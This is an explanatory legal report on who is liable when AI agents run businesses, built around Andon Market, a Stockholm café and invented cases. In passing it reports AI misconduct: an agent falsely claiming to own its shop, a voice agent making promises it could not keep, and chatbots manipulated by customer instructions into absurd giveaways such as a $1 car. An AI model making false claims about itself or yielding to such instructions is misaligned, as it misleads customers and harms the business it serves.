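# Who answers to customers harmed by a fully AI-operated business?

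## What an AI-operated business is and who stands behind it

In an AI-operated business, an AI agent does the manager's work, which may include picking stock, setting prices, answering customers and paying suppliers. "AI agent" here means software built on an AI model that takes actions without a person approving each step. The agent may give a customer wrong information or spend a client's money on the wrong thing. The rules that determine who bears the loss were mostly developed for businesses with human managers, and it isn't always obvious how they apply to AI-operated ones.

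Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026, is a well-documented example. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI systems behave when they run real businesses, signed a three-year lease on the premises. It gave an AI agent $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to set up a profitable shop there, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). The agent is called Luna and runs on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Andon Labs wrote in its launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, that it left the agent to "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

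### What the agent decides and what people do

Luna, the shop's AI agent, chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote in the shop's second week, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input. That week, Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, made consignment deals with artists and changed staff schedules, all without prior human approval. Luna has access to a bank account, sales data, email, a phone system and the website. When a checkout tool broke, Luna went to "the Board", its name for the people at Andon Labs.

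People do the physical work and hold the legal positions. Andon Labs employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's reason: "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, the agent said that it escalates changes of hours, big spending and policy shifts to people, and named a member of Andon Labs' team who handles certain approvals.

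The shop made its first dismissal in August 2026, of a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but lost track of it, so Andon Labs told the agent to look up its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Observers disagree about how much of the shop the agent runs. Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, wrote that Luna had taken complete control, with the founders free to sit back and observe. An SFGate reporter, excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), thought that humans still had to rubber-stamp every decision. A shop worker told Pirate Wires that the AI boss was "a damn near non-entity". These accounts are mostly consistent if people review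 large or delicate decisions but leave routine ones unchecked. The routine ones matter most to customers. A decision to fire an employee was reviewed, but nobody checks what the agent tells a caller about what the shop stocks or when someone will ring back.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has the same structure. Andon Labs signed the lease there too and handed the café to an agent named Mona, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona runs on Google's Gemini model and handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quotes a post in which Andon Labs says the agent ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the staff objected, the agent suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would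 probably explode.

So a "fully AI-operated" business may still involve people, but no person approves its routine decisions. In Stockholm, the baristas act as an informal check because they see the eggs arrive. A purely online business may have nobody in that position, and firms are already selling the tools to start one. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent that it offers for running any company, with access to email, phone and banking. It is a research preview with a waiting list. *NanoCorp*, a profile on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes another start-up that promises an autonomous company from a single prompt, "with no human intervention".

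### Errors and false statements on record

Many of the known errors cost only Andon Labs money. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet bowl covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the storefront.

Customers have had trouble as well. John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, visited in June 2026 and tried to buy something. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone in the shop, but Luna was offline, and the human employee had no authority to take any payment. The pair then spent about two weeks on email, dealing with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and their mugs arrived broken.

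In the Sherwood News interview, Luna admitted that its voice agent, Wren, had given some customers wrong information and made promises the shop couldn't keep, such as offering to call back when the system cannot make outbound calls. An AI agent's account of its own conduct is weak evidence, but here the interviewer could confirm the point because he had waited for a call that never came. Some job applicants learned they were talking to an AI only if they asked.

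The false statement most relevant to liability is about ownership. On its website, Andon Market (2026) called itself "San Francisco's first AI-owned retail store", and Luna, its AI agent, added, "I'm an AI — and I own this store." Luna repeated the claim to Sherwood News, then said later in the same interview that the shop is "fully owned by Andon Labs Inc." Only the later answer can be right. A customer with a broken mug who believed the website would mistake the software for the owner.

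The documented harm to Andon Market's customers is small: some wasted time, a few unkept promises and broken crockery. But the same kinds of error (a wrong answer about a product, a purchase that makes no sense) become expensive once an agent repeats them across thousands of orders or has a large budget to spend.

### Why a claim must reach a person or a company

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold property, make contracts and answer a claim in court in its own name. Human beings and companies are legal persons, but under current law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, AI systems are not. Luna can use a bank account, but the money in it belongs to a company, and a court cannot order Luna to pay anyone. Some writers have proposed companies that an AI would manage without any human, but the defendant would still be the company, not the software.

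Luna's post offers a different test of responsibility, whether the agent "owns the outcomes", and claims that the agent does. That is legally wrong. If the shop fails, Andon Labs loses the money and still has a lease to deal with.

The word "agent" adds to the confusion because it has a separate meaning in law. A legal agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, and can bind the principal to contracts. Calling software an "AI agent" does not by itself make it a legal agent, so a court that wants to hold a business to what its software told a customer needs another legal basis. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for treating what the AI agent said or did as said or done by the business. The business may respond with an autonomy defence, the argument that it isn't liable because the AI acted on its own.

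### The parties to a loss

Five kinds of party can be involved when an AI-run business loses someone's money. The table shows what each controls, using Andon Market as the example.

| Party | At Andon Market | What the party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Customer or client | People who buy from the shop | What to buy, how to pay, whether to complain. A client also decides how much money to hand over and with what instructions |
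| Operator | Andon Labs | The agent's instructions, permissions and budget, and whether to switch it off |
| Developer | Anthropic for the model, Andon Labs for the agent built on it | How the model or product behaves, its built-in limits and warnings, and the terms on which others may use it |
| Payment firms | Stripe for payments, Square for the kiosk | Whether the seller can take cards at all, and the handling of disputed payments |
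| Insurer | Any firm that insures the shop | Which losses the policy covers, its price, and the precautions it requires |

A customer buys goods or services from the business, while a client entrusts it with money or a task. The operator is the person or company that puts the AI agent to work and takes the profit. It has the most direct control over oversight, which here means the human review, spending limits, logs, testing and shut-off controls that catch or prevent the agent's errors. For example, Andon Labs could have let the shop worker take card payments whenever Luna went offline, which would have spared two visitors two weeks of email.

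The developer is the company that built the model or the agent product. At Andon Market, one company is both the operator and the developer of the agent, so a customer has little need to work out whether the fault lay in the product or in how the shop used it. With Pion, Andon Labs will supply the agent, but someone else will run the business and take the profit. Where Pion runs on another company's model, that company will be a second developer. The operator and each developer can then blame one another when a customer is harmed.

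A card payment involves two banks. The issuer gave the customer the card, and the acquirer handles card payments for the seller. A customer can dispute a card payment and have it reversed through the card network (a chargeback) without going to court. An insurer is involved only if the operator or developer has bought a policy that covers this kind of mistake.

### The legal terms

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. Someone who breaks it normally owes the other side enough money to put them where they would have been if the promise had been kept. A buyer who pays for a mug and receives a broken one has this kind of claim against the seller.

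A tort is a civil wrong, such as deceit or careless injury, that does not depend on a contract. A customer can therefore, in principle, bring a tort claim against a company they never dealt with, such as the developer.

Negligence is a tort that makes a defendant liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show what a careful operator would have done, which can be hard when there are few other AI-operated businesses to compare with. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm whether or not it was careless. In the United States, this rule commonly applies to sellers of defective products that injure someone. If a mug from Andon Market shattered because of a defect and cut the buyer's hand, the buyer might not need to prove carelessness. Contract claims usually don't require that proof either. A shop that promises an intact mug and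 delivers a broken one has broken its promise, even if it packed the mug carefully.

Pure economic loss is loss of money without injury to a person or damage to property. Courts in the United States and England often refuse to award damages for it in negligence claims unless the two sides had a contract or some other special relationship. This restriction matters a great deal for AI-operated businesses because an AI agent that misdescribes a product or wastes a budget usually causes only financial loss.

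Under limited liability, a company's owners do not pay its debts from their own property, so what a customer of Andon Market could collect depends on which company is the seller. If the shop is just a trading name of Andon Labs Inc., a customer who wins in court can pursue everything Andon Labs owns. If it is a separate subsidiary, the customer can generally reach only what the subsidiary owns. The shop's $100,000 was down to $60,000 by September 2026, according to the SFGate report on Slashdot. Luna's phrase "fully owned by Andon Labs Inc." fits either arrangement. Business Insider, in a passage that Slashdot also quotes, reports that the founders signed the lease. They presumably signed for the company, since people who sign in their own names owe the rent themselves.

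### Two examples: SHOP and AGENCY

Andon Market's problems are too small to test these rules properly, so this report uses the two invented cases below. Their figures stay the same throughout.

SHOP is an AI-run online shop that takes 40,000 card orders a month. Its agent wrongly tells 2,000 buyers that a $60 adapter fits their laptop. The adapters are useless to them, so they lose $120,000 in total. The company behind the shop has $55,000 in assets.

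No single buyer has lost enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. Even if all 2,000 won in court, and the company had no other debts and spent nothing on its defense, an equal split of $55,000 would give each buyer $27.50, less than half the price of the adapter. The buyers would bear the remaining $65,000 of the loss unless they could recover it from someone else. Such a company is at least partly judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay what a court could order.

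AGENCY is an AI-run advertising agency. A client gives it $50,000 to spend on advertisements, and over a weekend the AI agent spends it all promoting a product the client has discontinued. The advertisements ran as ordered, so the platform that sold the space has a good argument for keeping the money. Many service contracts limit what the supplier owes to roughly a year's fees. The client paid AGENCY $6,000 in fees in the past year, so such a limit would let it recover only about $6,000 of its $50,000 loss from the agency.

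## When the AI's statements and deals bind the business

SHOP's 2,000 buyers can sue over the wrong advice about the adapter only if that advice legally counts as the shop's own. Agency law has long treated a human sales assistant's advice this way. For software, a court can reach the same result by extending agency law to the AI agent by analogy, or by treating the agent as the operator's instrument, like a cash register or a printed price list. The choice makes no difference in most everyday sales, but it matters when a customer talks the agent into an absurd bargain or when the software gets something wrong even though the operator took care.

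### How a human agent binds a business

An agency relationship begins when a principal shows that it wants someone to act on its behalf and under its control, and that person agrees. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe actual authority as the power to do what the principal has told the agent to do. Because instructions can't cover everything, actual authority includes implied authority to do whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to need. In their example, a principal allows up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. The agent may choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable lately. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and owes the principal the extra $50.

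A customer can't see those instructions, so the law also recognises apparent authority. The standard account is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of American case law, which courts often follow though it does not bind them. Under the Restatement, an agent who lacks permission can still bind the business if the customer reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the business did. Putting someone behind the counter in a company shirt is usually enough. If the owner has privately forbidden discounts above 10% and the shop assistant gives 20%, the customer keeps the 20%. If the assistant offers a $900 television for $9, the customer has a much weaker case, because few people would believe the assistant was allowed to do that.

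Under a separate rule for torts, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them carefully. It usually isn't liable if the employee had left their work to pursue their own business. So a customer who gets bad advice from an assistant has to show that the assistant was careless, but not that the owner was.

### Why software is not a legal agent

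The Restatement, drafted under Duke University law professor Deborah DeMott, defines principals and agents as persons. According to its commentary, computer programs can be neither and are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody anticipated, its user is in the same legal position as if any other equipment had malfunctioned.

One practical reason for the definition is that an agent must agree to act under the principal's control, and software cannot legally agree to anything. Another is that the law disciplines human agents who exceed their authority by making them pay and, in bad cases, by prosecuting them. Riedl and Desai, citing earlier work by DeMott, note that these penalties do not apply to a software agent.

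The commentary is twenty years old and describes the programs of its time. A court could decide that the description is out of date. But the problem of penalties remains, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology, also treats AI as having no legal personality.

A company that supplies AI can be a legal agent because it is a legal person. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a claim that a vendor of AI hiring software had acted as an employer's agent, but the alleged agent was the vendor, not its software.

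### Statutes on electronic agents

American legislatures dealt with automated contracts long before language models ran businesses. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without review by an individual. Despite the word "agent," this isn't agency law. The drafters explained in their official comments that an electronic agent is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results.

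Section 14 of UETA allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. It also allows a person to contract with an electronic agent, for instance by clicking a button they know will complete the order. SHOP therefore can't argue that, because nobody there saw the order, it never agreed to sell an adapter. Ordinary contract law determines what the contract requires of SHOP.

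The drafters had programs with fixed rules in mind, but they also foresaw software that would act autonomously and wrote that courts could read the definition to cover it. Such a reading hardly seems necessary for an agent like Luna, Andon Market's AI manager, which already fits the statute's wording.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define when an action is attributable. The working rule that the user is responsible for the tool's actions comes from UETA's comments and from case law.

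UETA also favours the customer when there is an error. A customer who orders ten adapters instead of one can undo the mistake if the system gave no chance to correct it, provided the customer reports it promptly, returns the goods and hasn't benefited from them. The statute gives the operator no matching right when its own agent makes the error, so it has to rely on the general law of mistake.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, went further in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under an optional rule that countries can adopt, a customer can't rely on an action if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew or should have known that the operator did not expect it. Even if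 nobody at SHOP expected the wrong advice about adapters, the buyers had no way to know that, so the advice would still count against SHOP. The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, just after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website where the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay, though one of its representatives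 admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but did not explain why. The well-known phrase "a separate legal entity" is the tribunal's paraphrase of this argument, not the airline's wording. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. This is the instrument approach, though Rivers did not use the term. Agency law would not have helped the airline either, because businesses are liable for much of what their agents and employees tell customers.

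Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, so attributing the statement to Air Canada was not enough to make the airline liable. Air Canada had to owe Moffatt a duty of care and to have carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and Moffatt had to have reasonably relied on that statement and lost money as a result. The duty came from the commercial relationship between airline and passenger, which also allows a negligence claim for pure economic loss.

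On carelessness, Rivers noted that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the bereavement page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of its website against another. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so Rivers had little other evidence to consider. An operator that presented test records and error rates might have a stronger defense.

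Moffatt received C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages are C$20 too low because the tribunal made two C$10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour.

The decision has limited weight as a precedent. It does not bind any court, and Rivers reached it on written submissions from a self-represented Moffatt and an Air Canada employee. A commentary in Business Law Today concedes that it is "not a court decision". Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, because a court could reach the same result from older cases without relying on *Moffatt*. The decision also doesn't settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline, because Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never filed a copy.

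### Absurd bargains and whose knowledge counts

An AI agent can also agree to a price that no reasonable seller would accept. The leading case on this kind of automated bargain is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded through a program that set its own quotes. When market data ran short, the program defaulted to offering to sell one ether for 10 bitcoin, about 250 times the going rate.

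In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut off the data. The exchange's software began closing out other customers' positions by buying ether at whatever price was available, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for roughly 3,092 bitcoin, when it would have received about 12 at the normal rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms made completed trades irreversible.

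Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew it. No human knew about these trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew from the time he wrote it until the contracts were formed. They found that he had not set the fallback price knowing that someone would accept it by mistake, or in order to profit from such a mistake. They also thought that the other traders had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. The defence therefore failed, and B2C2 won on breach of contract.

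Lord Mance dissented. He would have let Quoine undo the trades because any reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The knowledge question is easier when a shop's customers are human. In *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall.com* (2005), a website had listed a S$3,854 printer at S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The same court found that the buyers knew the price was an error, so the shop did not have to deliver. *Quoine* matters more when the customer also uses software to buy.

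It isn't clear how well the majority's method would work for an AI agent built on a language model. The judges stressed that the programs in *Quoine* were deterministic (the same input always produces the same output), so it made sense to examine the programmer's state of mind. At Andon Market, nobody programmed the prices. Anthropic trained the model and Andon Labs wrote the instructions, and perhaps neither had a view on what a mug should cost. Lord Mance's approach is easier to apply because it depends on what a reasonable person would think of the price, which a court can decide without identifying a programmer.

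American law lets operators escape mistaken contracts more easily. In many states a business can undo a contract that it made by mistake if the customer had reason to know of the error, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper had mistakenly advertised a dealer's used Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995, and California's Supreme Court released the dealer even though the buyer didn't know about the error. The rule does not protect a business that has accepted the risk of the error. An operator that lets an AI agent set prices without review, knowing that it sometimes gets them wrong, has arguably accepted that risk, unlike the dealer in *Donovan*, whose advertisement was wrong because of someone else's one-off mistake.

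### California's ban on the autonomy defence

An operator that can't deny the contract may still argue, when a customer sues over harm, that the AI acted on its own. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defence that it autonomously caused the harm. This covers both the operator and the developer, and the bill's definition of AI is broad enough to include any agent that runs a business.

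The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of AB 316, describes the bill's ban on the autonomy defence as "largely preemptive" and notes that the defence had not been tested in court. Defendants in AI cases had relied on other arguments, such as free speech, the federal immunity for online platforms, or the plaintiff's failure to prove an element of the claim, and they can still use them. AB 316 does not create a new right to sue, so a customer who sues for negligence still has to prove a duty, a failure of care, causation and loss.

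Under the final text of the bill, defendants keep every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may show that another person or company was at fault. Senate amendments clarified these points before the bill passed. The final text is hard to reconcile with the objection from TechNet, an association of technology executives, that the bill risked imposing strict liability for any harm associated with AI and would shut out arguments about foreseeability and user error.

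Foreseeability could be the largest gap. According to the legislative analysis, the bill was meant to rule out the claim that an AI "acted unforeseeably", but the enacted text allows evidence on foreseeability. A defendant could avoid the word "autonomous" and plead that no reasonable operator would have foreseen the error.

Ordinary tort law offers a decent answer to this plea. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the precise way it comes about. They argue that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have already put operators on notice. On that reasoning, SHOP needed to foresee only that its agent would sometimes give customers wrong product information, not the specific mix-up over one adapter. By late 2026, it would be difficult to claim that such errors were unforeseeable.

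### Where agency law and the instrument approach differ

DeMott's Restatement treats software as an instrument. Riedl and Desai also warn against equating AI agents with human ones, but they think agency law is still useful because it has long dealt with incomplete instructions. They use the term "errant tool problem" for cases where software goes beyond its user's wishes, such as a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), go further and see AI programs as acting on behalf of human principals. Since a program has no intentions for a court to examine, they would judge its conduct by objective standards such as reasonable care. They think a business should not get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

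When an AI agent breaches private instructions, the choice of theory rarely matters. Suppose SHOP has told its agent never to discount by more than 10%, and the agent sells a $60 adapter for $48. Under agency law, the customer relies on apparent authority, since SHOP put the agent on its website to make sales. If the law treats the agent as an instrument, SHOP itself has offered the adapter at $48. The customer gets the adapter for $48 under either theory.

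A deep discount is a harder case. If the agent sells the adapter for $15, agency law requires the customer to prove a reasonable belief that the agent had authority to sell at that price. The instrument approach shifts the burden of proof to the operator, because the contract at $15 stands unless SHOP can establish a mistake that excuses it. A customer who fails to show apparent authority can sometimes sue a human agent for claiming a power the agent didn't have. Software can't be sued, so a court that applied the rules on authority without that remedy would leave the customer worse off than in an ordinary shop.

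Customers can cause the error themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts when employees prompted it to. A later version at the Wall Street Journal gave away a PlayStation 5. Asking for a discount isn't wrongful, and a customer who haggles a chatbot down by 20% has a binding deal on either theory. But a promise to give away a PlayStation for nothing is generally not a contract, though the business may have difficulty getting the console back once it has handed it over.

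In extreme cases, the customer loses under both approaches. In December 2023 a visitor to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website instructed its chatbot to agree to anything, then got it to "sell" a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. No reasonable person would think the dealer had authorised that sale or that the offer was serious. A customer who hides instructions in a message to make an AI agent drop its price is in an even worse position, because a court could treat the trick as fraud. The uncertain cases lie between the $15 adapter and the $1 car, and there is little case law on them.

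The most important difference is in tort, where agency law favours the customer. Even an AI agent that a shop has tested thoroughly and monitors well can give a wrong answer now and then. If a human assistant carelessly gave that answer, the employer would be liable however well it had trained the assistant. If the AI is only an instrument, the customer has to show that the shop itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising it, and the shop may not have been. A shop could therefore reduce its exposure to negligence claims by replacing its staff with software.

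Ayres and Balkin's position would prevent this. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as carelessness by a program. A court could compare the answer with what a competent human assistant would have said, but AI agents make some mistakes that no person would make and avoid many that people often make. AB 316 doesn't resolve the problem, because it removes a defense without changing what the customer has to prove. For now, the statutes and the Restatement support the instrument approach, and customers with a contract claim can avoid the question of carelessness.

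Blycha and colleagues think the whole area has a "legal attribution gap". They argue that technical protocols can show that an AI agent had permission to access a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted it authority. They propose registering AI agents and tying each one to an identified legal person. Their argument overstates the problem for a shop with one agent and a name on its website, because a customer knows whom to sue. It is more convincing for a chain of agents from several companies, where a buyer's agent may deal with a seller's agent that has passed part of the job to a third agent.

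### The uncertainty in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, whose model runs Andon Market's agent, told investors before going public in November 2026 that the legal attribution of agents' actions is unsettled. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned, in a prospectus the news agency saw in September, that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents under an uncertain legal framework. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the company was unsure when, or whether, an agent's action can legally bind the person or organisation that deployed it. The public filing in October lists the claims that Anthropic could face, including negligence and consumer protection claims (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude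 advisor offering expands*).

These warnings should be discounted somewhat, because companies write the risk section of a prospectus partly to protect themselves against shareholders who might later say they weren't warned, and so have reason to mention every doubt. Under UETA, there is little doubt that a retail sale through a shop's own website binds the operator. Doubt about whether the operator is bound is more realistic for the agents Anthropic had in mind, which can work inside a customer's systems for days and may delete data or move money. A person affected by such an action may have seen nothing from the deploying company that would justify believing the agent had authority.

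### What the buyers can claim from SHOP

SHOP's buyers have a strong case that the agent's deals and statements count as SHOP's own. Each order is a contract under section 14 of UETA, and the agent's answer about the adapter is part of what SHOP told the buyer. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every state, a seller's statement of fact about the goods becomes an express warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain. The buyer doesn't have to prove that the seller intended to give a warranty or was careless. "This adapter fits your laptop" is clearly a statement of this kind, so a buyer with a useless adapter can claim the $60.

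The buyers may have a second warranty claim. A seller who has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for, and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement, implicitly promises that the goods will suit that purpose. Here the buyers told only the AI agent which laptop they owned. Agency law generally treats what an agent learns while acting for the principal as known to the principal. If the AI agent is an instrument rather than a legal agent, a court would have to find that messages in SHOP's own system gave SHOP reason to know. It probably would, since a business that invites customers to type in their laptop model can hardly claim not to know it.

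The mistake defence does not help SHOP. The price was normal and the answer plausible, so buyers had no reason to suspect an error, and requiring a shop to refund $60 for an adapter that doesn't fit is not unconscionable. In California, SHOP cannot defend a claim over harm by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. A court elsewhere would probably reject that argument, as happened in the Air Canada case.

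SHOP's best defense is its terms of sale, which may warn that the assistant makes mistakes and that buyers should check the specifications. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a disclaimer that cannot reasonably be reconciled with an express warranty generally fails. But SHOP may also have a clause making the written terms the entire agreement, and a court might then refuse to consider the chat at all. The buyers would also need proof of what the agent told them. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, but a buyer who closed the chat window may depend on logs that only SHOP holds.

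## Consumer protection law when no human meant to deceive

SHOP's 2,000 buyers have good warranty claims, but few people will go to court over a $60 adapter, and the shop's terms of sale may get in the way. Consumer protection statutes help because a seller usually can't contract out of them and a public agency can bring one case for all the buyers. Legislators wrote these statutes mainly with dishonest sellers in mind, though, and nobody at SHOP told a lie. The absence of a lie has little bearing on whether SHOP broke the law, but it greatly affects whether the buyers get any money.

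### The federal test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Act, and under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material. Mufarrige (2026), the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, describes materiality in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* as "what affects the choices or conduct of consumers".

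SHOP's answer about the adapter easily meets this test. It was false, and a buyer who typed in a laptop model and got a clear yes had good reason to believe it. It was also material, because whether an adapter fits matters to anyone buying one. Mufarrige treats function, along with price, as one of the main things people buy on, and says privacy often matters less to them. The fact that the other 38,000 orders that month were fine would do little to help SHOP's defense, because the test is based on what a reasonable person who received the answer would have understood.

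The test does not depend on the seller's state of mind, and courts have long held that good faith is no defence to a deception charge. But a buyer who sued SHOP for the tort of deceit would have to prove that someone knew the answer was false or didn't care whether it was true, which is difficult when software composed the answer and no person saw it.

A general warning that "our assistant can make mistakes" probably wouldn't protect SHOP. The FTC looks at the overall impression on the consumer, and small print doesn't normally cure a specific false statement. A prominent warning beside each answer, with a link to the manufacturer's compatibility list, would give SHOP a better argument.

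The FTC can also use the ban on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial. The FTC could use this theory to argue that SHOP ran its agent without sensible checks, and the deception theory to challenge the agent's answers.

### What the FTC can recover

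Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so they depend on the FTC to get their money back. For about forty years it did so by going straight to federal court under Section 13(b) of the Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this section doesn't authorise monetary awards. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the FTC told a Senate committee in April that Section 13(b) had produced the overwhelming majority of refunds in its fraud cases, and asked Congress to restore the power.

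When a seller has violated only the general ban on deception, the FTC's remaining route to money is slow. It must first win a final cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceeding, then sue for money in federal court (DLA Piper, *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context*, 2026). In that suit, the statute requires the FTC to show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent.

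That requirement could help an AI-run shop a lot. SHOP would argue that a wrong answer about a plug is a mistake, which no reasonable person would call dishonest. That argument is fair for the first few days, but it gets weaker as complaints arrive and the agent keeps giving the same answer, because a reasonable person who knew about the complaints would see that the shop was taking money based on a claim it had reason to think was untrue.

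The FTC can seek refunds more quickly if the seller also broke a more specific rule or statute, because it can then ask a court for them directly. The statute it usually uses is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, but that covers online subscriptions and wouldn't apply to a one-time purchase of an adapter.

The FTC has also used the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which prohibits getting people's bank details through false statements. Mufarrige notes that the agency did so against Greystar, a large landlord, alleging that false rent figures had induced people to hand over card or bank details for application fees. Greystar settled and agreed to pay $23 million in refunds. SHOP's buyers also entered their card numbers after reading something false, so the theory would fit. But applying a law that Congress aimed at con artists to a software error nobody intended would be ambitious.

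### State laws and Utah's rule on generative AI

Every state has its own statute on deceptive practices, and nearly all of them let consumers sue. Some set a minimum award so that small losses are worth pursuing. The minimum is $50 in New York and $25 in Massachusetts, too low to help someone who lost $60, but both statutes also let a winning consumer recover lawyers' fees. The District of Columbia allows $1,500 per violation or three times the loss, whichever is greater. SHOP's buyers probably live all over the country, so an average state would have about 40 of them, and only a few could use the statutes with the largest awards.

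Unusually, California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act excuses a seller from damages if the seller proves that the violation was an unintentional error, that it had reasonable procedures to avoid such errors, and that it offered an appropriate remedy. An operator could use this defence if it tests its agent against the manufacturers' specifications, logs what the agent tells people and refunds promptly, but not if it just switched the agent on.

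The facts suit a class action by the adapter buyers, since the agent told all of them much the same thing and SHOP's logs should record it. The main obstacle is the terms of sale. Many online shops require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator, and the Supreme Court's decision in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) makes such clauses enforceable in most consumer contracts. If SHOP's terms include one and the buyers properly agreed to it, a class action is unlikely to proceed.

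Those clauses do not bind state attorneys general, and *AMG* did not affect their powers under state law. The FTC now often sues alongside them. In April 2026, the FTC and Maryland's attorney general settled with Lindsay Automotive Group, a car dealer accused of deceptive pricing. Over $75 million in charges may be eligible for refunds, which the FTC says Maryland will administer.

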